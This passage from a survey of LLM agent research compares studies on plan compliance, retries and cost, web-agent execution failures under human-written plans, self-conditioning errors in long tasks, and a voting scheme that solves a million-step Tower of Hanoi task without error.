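People find such cases hard to judge too. Two annotators read 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71 of them, when about 55 would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35 between the two people, and 0.31 and 0.34 between the verifier and each of them. The verifier thus agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but that agreement is weak. The percentages are rough, and nobody checked them against human judgment on the other three benchmarks.

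The program's enforcement also doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish its plan. It fixes the order in which steps run, but the agent can still run out of moves. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4's enforced hierarchical plans had nearly 14 steps on average, and the agent completed only two of them. This was still the most successful condition on that benchmark, so its success didn't come from carrying out the whole plan.

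### Plan quality, retries and cost

Better plans in some conditions could also explain the differences. As a test, another model rated each ALFWorld plan from 0 to 3 without seeing how the agent performed with it. DeepSeek-V4's plans for the ordinary loop averaged 2.84, and the agent succeeded in 48% of games with them. Its search plans averaged 2.53, but the agent succeeded in about 91% of games.

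Within each condition, the correlation between a plan's rating and success was never stronger than 0.181, so the rating explained at most about 3% of the variation in outcomes. This is better evidence against using such ratings to predict success than against the value of good planning. Most of the average ratings were close to the maximum, which left little variation to correlate with success. The judge also couldn't see where the objects were in each household, so it could give a high rating to a plan that lost time by starting in the wrong room.

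Search has another advantage, because it gets several attempts at each task, 3.35 on average. The researchers therefore ran the plain loop three times and had the same kind of judge pick one run. They also counted how often at least one of the three runs succeeded, which is the best result a perfect judge could achieve:

| Benchmark and model | Loop, one run | Three runs, judge picks | Three runs, at least one succeeds | Enforced search |
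|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0% | 52.6% | 60.0% | 91.8% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 53.5% | 66.4% | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5% | 45.2% | 59.4% | 58.0% |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6 | 33.2% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 57.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4% | 41.0% | 51.3% | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6 | 17.9% | 30.4% | 38.1% | 29.6% |

On ALFWorld with DeepSeek-V4, retries explain only a small part of the gain. A single run of the hierarchical plan (84.0%) beat the best possible choice from three runs of the loop. On SWE-bench Verified, retries account for all of search's advantage. On WebArena, search did clearly better than the judge's pick but about as well as a perfect judge's pick. Search may have helped there partly because a judge can more easily tell apart runs based on different plans.

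Trying all four kinds of plan looked so promising because it gave the agent extra attempts at each task. With DeepSeek-V4, at least one of the four kinds succeeded in 95.3% of ALFWorld games, but search alone, run three times, succeeded at least once in 97.8%. In every combination the researchers tested this way, three attempts with the best single kind came within three percentage points of trying all four, so a developer would gain little from choosing a different kind of plan for each task.

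All these retries began from a reset environment, which real purchases and bookings don't allow.

Hierarchical plans and search generally generated more tokens than the other conditions because they called the model more often. Search often made the most calls, but its calls were shorter than those for hierarchical plans. On ALFWorld, search generated fewer tokens than hierarchical planning and won more games with both DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6. These figures exclude the tokens the model processed when rereading the history.

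### Whether a plan in the prompt helps

The two studies' results appear to conflict. In Liu and colleagues' runs, all four models solved more problems with the standard plan than without one. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, adding a plan to the loop raised the success rate in six of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in the other six. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.4 percentage points to a gain of 4.4, both on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark Liu and colleagues used.

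The most likely reason is the source of the plan. SWE-agent's plan contains advice from experienced developers, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it. It most helped the DeepSeek models, which tended to skip those phases without the plan. When a model writes its own plan at the start, it adds nothing it couldn't have worked out later in the loop, and it may guess wrong about files or rooms it hasn't seen. The trained planners described earlier fit this explanation, since their plans drew on experience of the environment and helped more than plans from a larger model without that experience.

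The studies also used different models and different agent programs, so this remains a guess. An experiment could test this by giving the same agent the standard plan, its own plan or no plan.

Comparing their measures of compliance can't settle the matter, because 0.83 is a score for covering four broad phases, while 25% is the rate of carrying out every step. An agent can go through all four phases of SWE-agent's plan and still ignore half the steps of a more detailed one.

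### Correct plans and failed web tasks

Giving agents good plans is a direct way to find out how many failures come from bad ones. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, did this for 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. Experts had already marked the essential intermediate points of each task. GPT-5-nano turned these into short plans, which the researchers corrected by hand.

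Even with these sound plans, the best model, GPT-5-nano, completed every subgoal in 38.5% of cases and succeeded at 36.4% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%.

GPT-5-nano's own plans left out only 4.2% of the steps in the human plans when it wrote in ordinary language, and 2.2% when it wrote in the style of PDDL, the formal planning language. Its main fault was adding too much. Its plans averaged 5.5 subgoals in ordinary language and 4.4 in PDDL, compared with three in the human plans. The longer plans also led to more actions per task, about 12 for ordinary language and nine for PDDL, compared with seven for the human plans. The PDDL plans still worked almost as well as the human ones.

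Aghzal and colleagues then looked at what GPT-5-nano did wrong while carrying out subgoals:

- 34% of its actions changed nothing on the page.
- 32% of the web addresses it tried to open directly didn't lead to a working page.
- About 17% of its actions took place outside the website it was supposed to use.
- In about 10% of the failures, it had repeated the same action more than three times.

In two tasks, the agent had the correct subgoal but failed to carry it out. In one, it had to select a theme park from a menu, but it kept clicking on the menu and trying to choose the park without success. In the other, it had to filter jobs by the safety department, but it clicked on a button labelled "Safety" and landed on a page about the company's safety practices.

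When the model had to write out the action and the page element in full, 34% of its actions were invalid. Having it pick from a numbered list of possible actions cut that to 2%, but it often chose arbitrarily when uncertain. The researchers suggest giving the executor a way to report that the page doesn't match the plan, so it isn't forced to click something.

One round of replanning substantially improved GPT-5-nano's success rate, although the new plans were less similar to the human ones. Some of that difference is harmless, because the model was prompted to list only the remaining steps if it could save the old plan, so completed steps would count as missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little, probably because the executor couldn't carry out even a better plan.

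These results support the researchers' conclusion that execution was the main bottleneck for these three small, cheap models from 2025, but they don't establish the exact share of failures at each level. GPT-5-nano judged whether each task had succeeded, and people agreed with it in only 43 of 50 cases. The human plans were also very coarse. "Go to the ticket store section" leaves the agent to work out which menu to open and what to do if the section has moved. A researcher could count that work as lower-level planning, and a more detailed plan would shift some of the same failures from execution to planning.

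That may also help explain why the planner was important in *Planner Matters!* and *PEAR*, where it could take over some of these smaller decisions during the run.

### Execution without any planning

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of many common words a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If the words are "river" (−30), "stone" (52) and "table" (14), in that order, the correct totals are −30, 22 and 36.

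All but the two smallest models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had to answer without reasoning first, its success rate for the whole sequence fell below half within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have stayed above half for 68 turns. So the models were getting less accurate as they went on, rather than just accumulating rare, independent errors as the simple formula for a long plan assumes.

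The researchers considered two causes. A longer history might be harder to use, or the model's earlier mistakes might make new ones more likely. To tell these apart, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. They judged each turn only by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, so an old error didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

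Accuracy on turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. A plausible reason is that models learn to continue text in the way it has gone so far, which makes mistakes more likely after a history full of them.

Larger models kept the total correct for longer but still showed self-conditioning. Reasoning before each answer removed it and let models carry out far more steps in one reply. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps without a chain of thought, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 completed more than 100. GPT-5, the best model in the test, reached over 2,100 steps, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 432.

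Sinha and colleagues argue that other researchers have mistaken such execution errors for an inability to reason or plan. Their experiment shows that this can happen, since the models failed even though they were given the complete plan. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary agent tasks, where looking up a number is rarely the hard part. An ordinary program could keep the total without errors, which is a good reason to give such subtasks to a tool.

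Self-conditioning may also be one reason a fresh context can help well before the old one is full. A subagent's context doesn't include the mistakes from earlier subtasks, although the lead agent can still pass on a wrong result.

### A million correct steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies an extreme form of this idea to the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for the 20 disks used in the paper.

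Each move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle was a separate subtask. Each call to the model contained only the current position, the previous move and a rule for finding the next one. The rule is to move the smallest disk in a fixed direction on every other turn and, on the turns in between, to make the only legal move with another disk. The model never saw the rest of the history, so self-conditioning couldn't build up.

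For each move, the program called the model repeatedly until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. It discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more likely to be wrong. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

The power of voting is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose that each reply is right with probability *p*, that errors are independent and that there is only one possible wrong answer. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability:

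1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

For *p* = 99%, this gives:

| Lead required | Chance that a move is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero |
| 3 | About 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | About 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes errors about 99 times rarer but adds only about one model call per move, so a very long task can be feasible with an unreliable model if each step is small.

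The calculation depends on errors being independent. If the model misreads a position the same way every time, more votes won't correct the mistake. If it gets a particular move right less than half the time, voting will usually select the wrong answer in this simplified case, and requiring a larger lead makes that more likely.

### What a supplied plan can show

Meyerson and colleagues showed that execution errors don't have to limit the length of a task. They didn't show that a model can plan a million steps, because they supplied the rule that breaks the puzzle down. The rule also produces unusually convenient subtasks. Each has exactly one right answer, everything needed to find it fits into a short prompt, and the program can collect the votes before making the move.

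Few steps of the Lisbon trip are like this. Taking the majority answer from ten calls to the model would be very reliable for adding the fare and the room price. For the cheapest fare, the calls might all give the same wrong figure of €180 if the model didn't search. For the choice between staying near the river and saving €40, the majority answer would only show the model's most common preference. Someone would also have to divide the trip into these questions first.

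The same limit applies to the other experiments with a supplied plan. They can show how often execution alone fails for a given model and level of detail. In Aghzal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-nano left 64% of tasks unsolved even with human plans, so better plans of the same kind could not have fixed most of its failures. But supplying a plan hides the failures the model would have made in finding one itself. Those could be the larger share of failures on tasks where nobody knows the right decomposition, such as new research problems.
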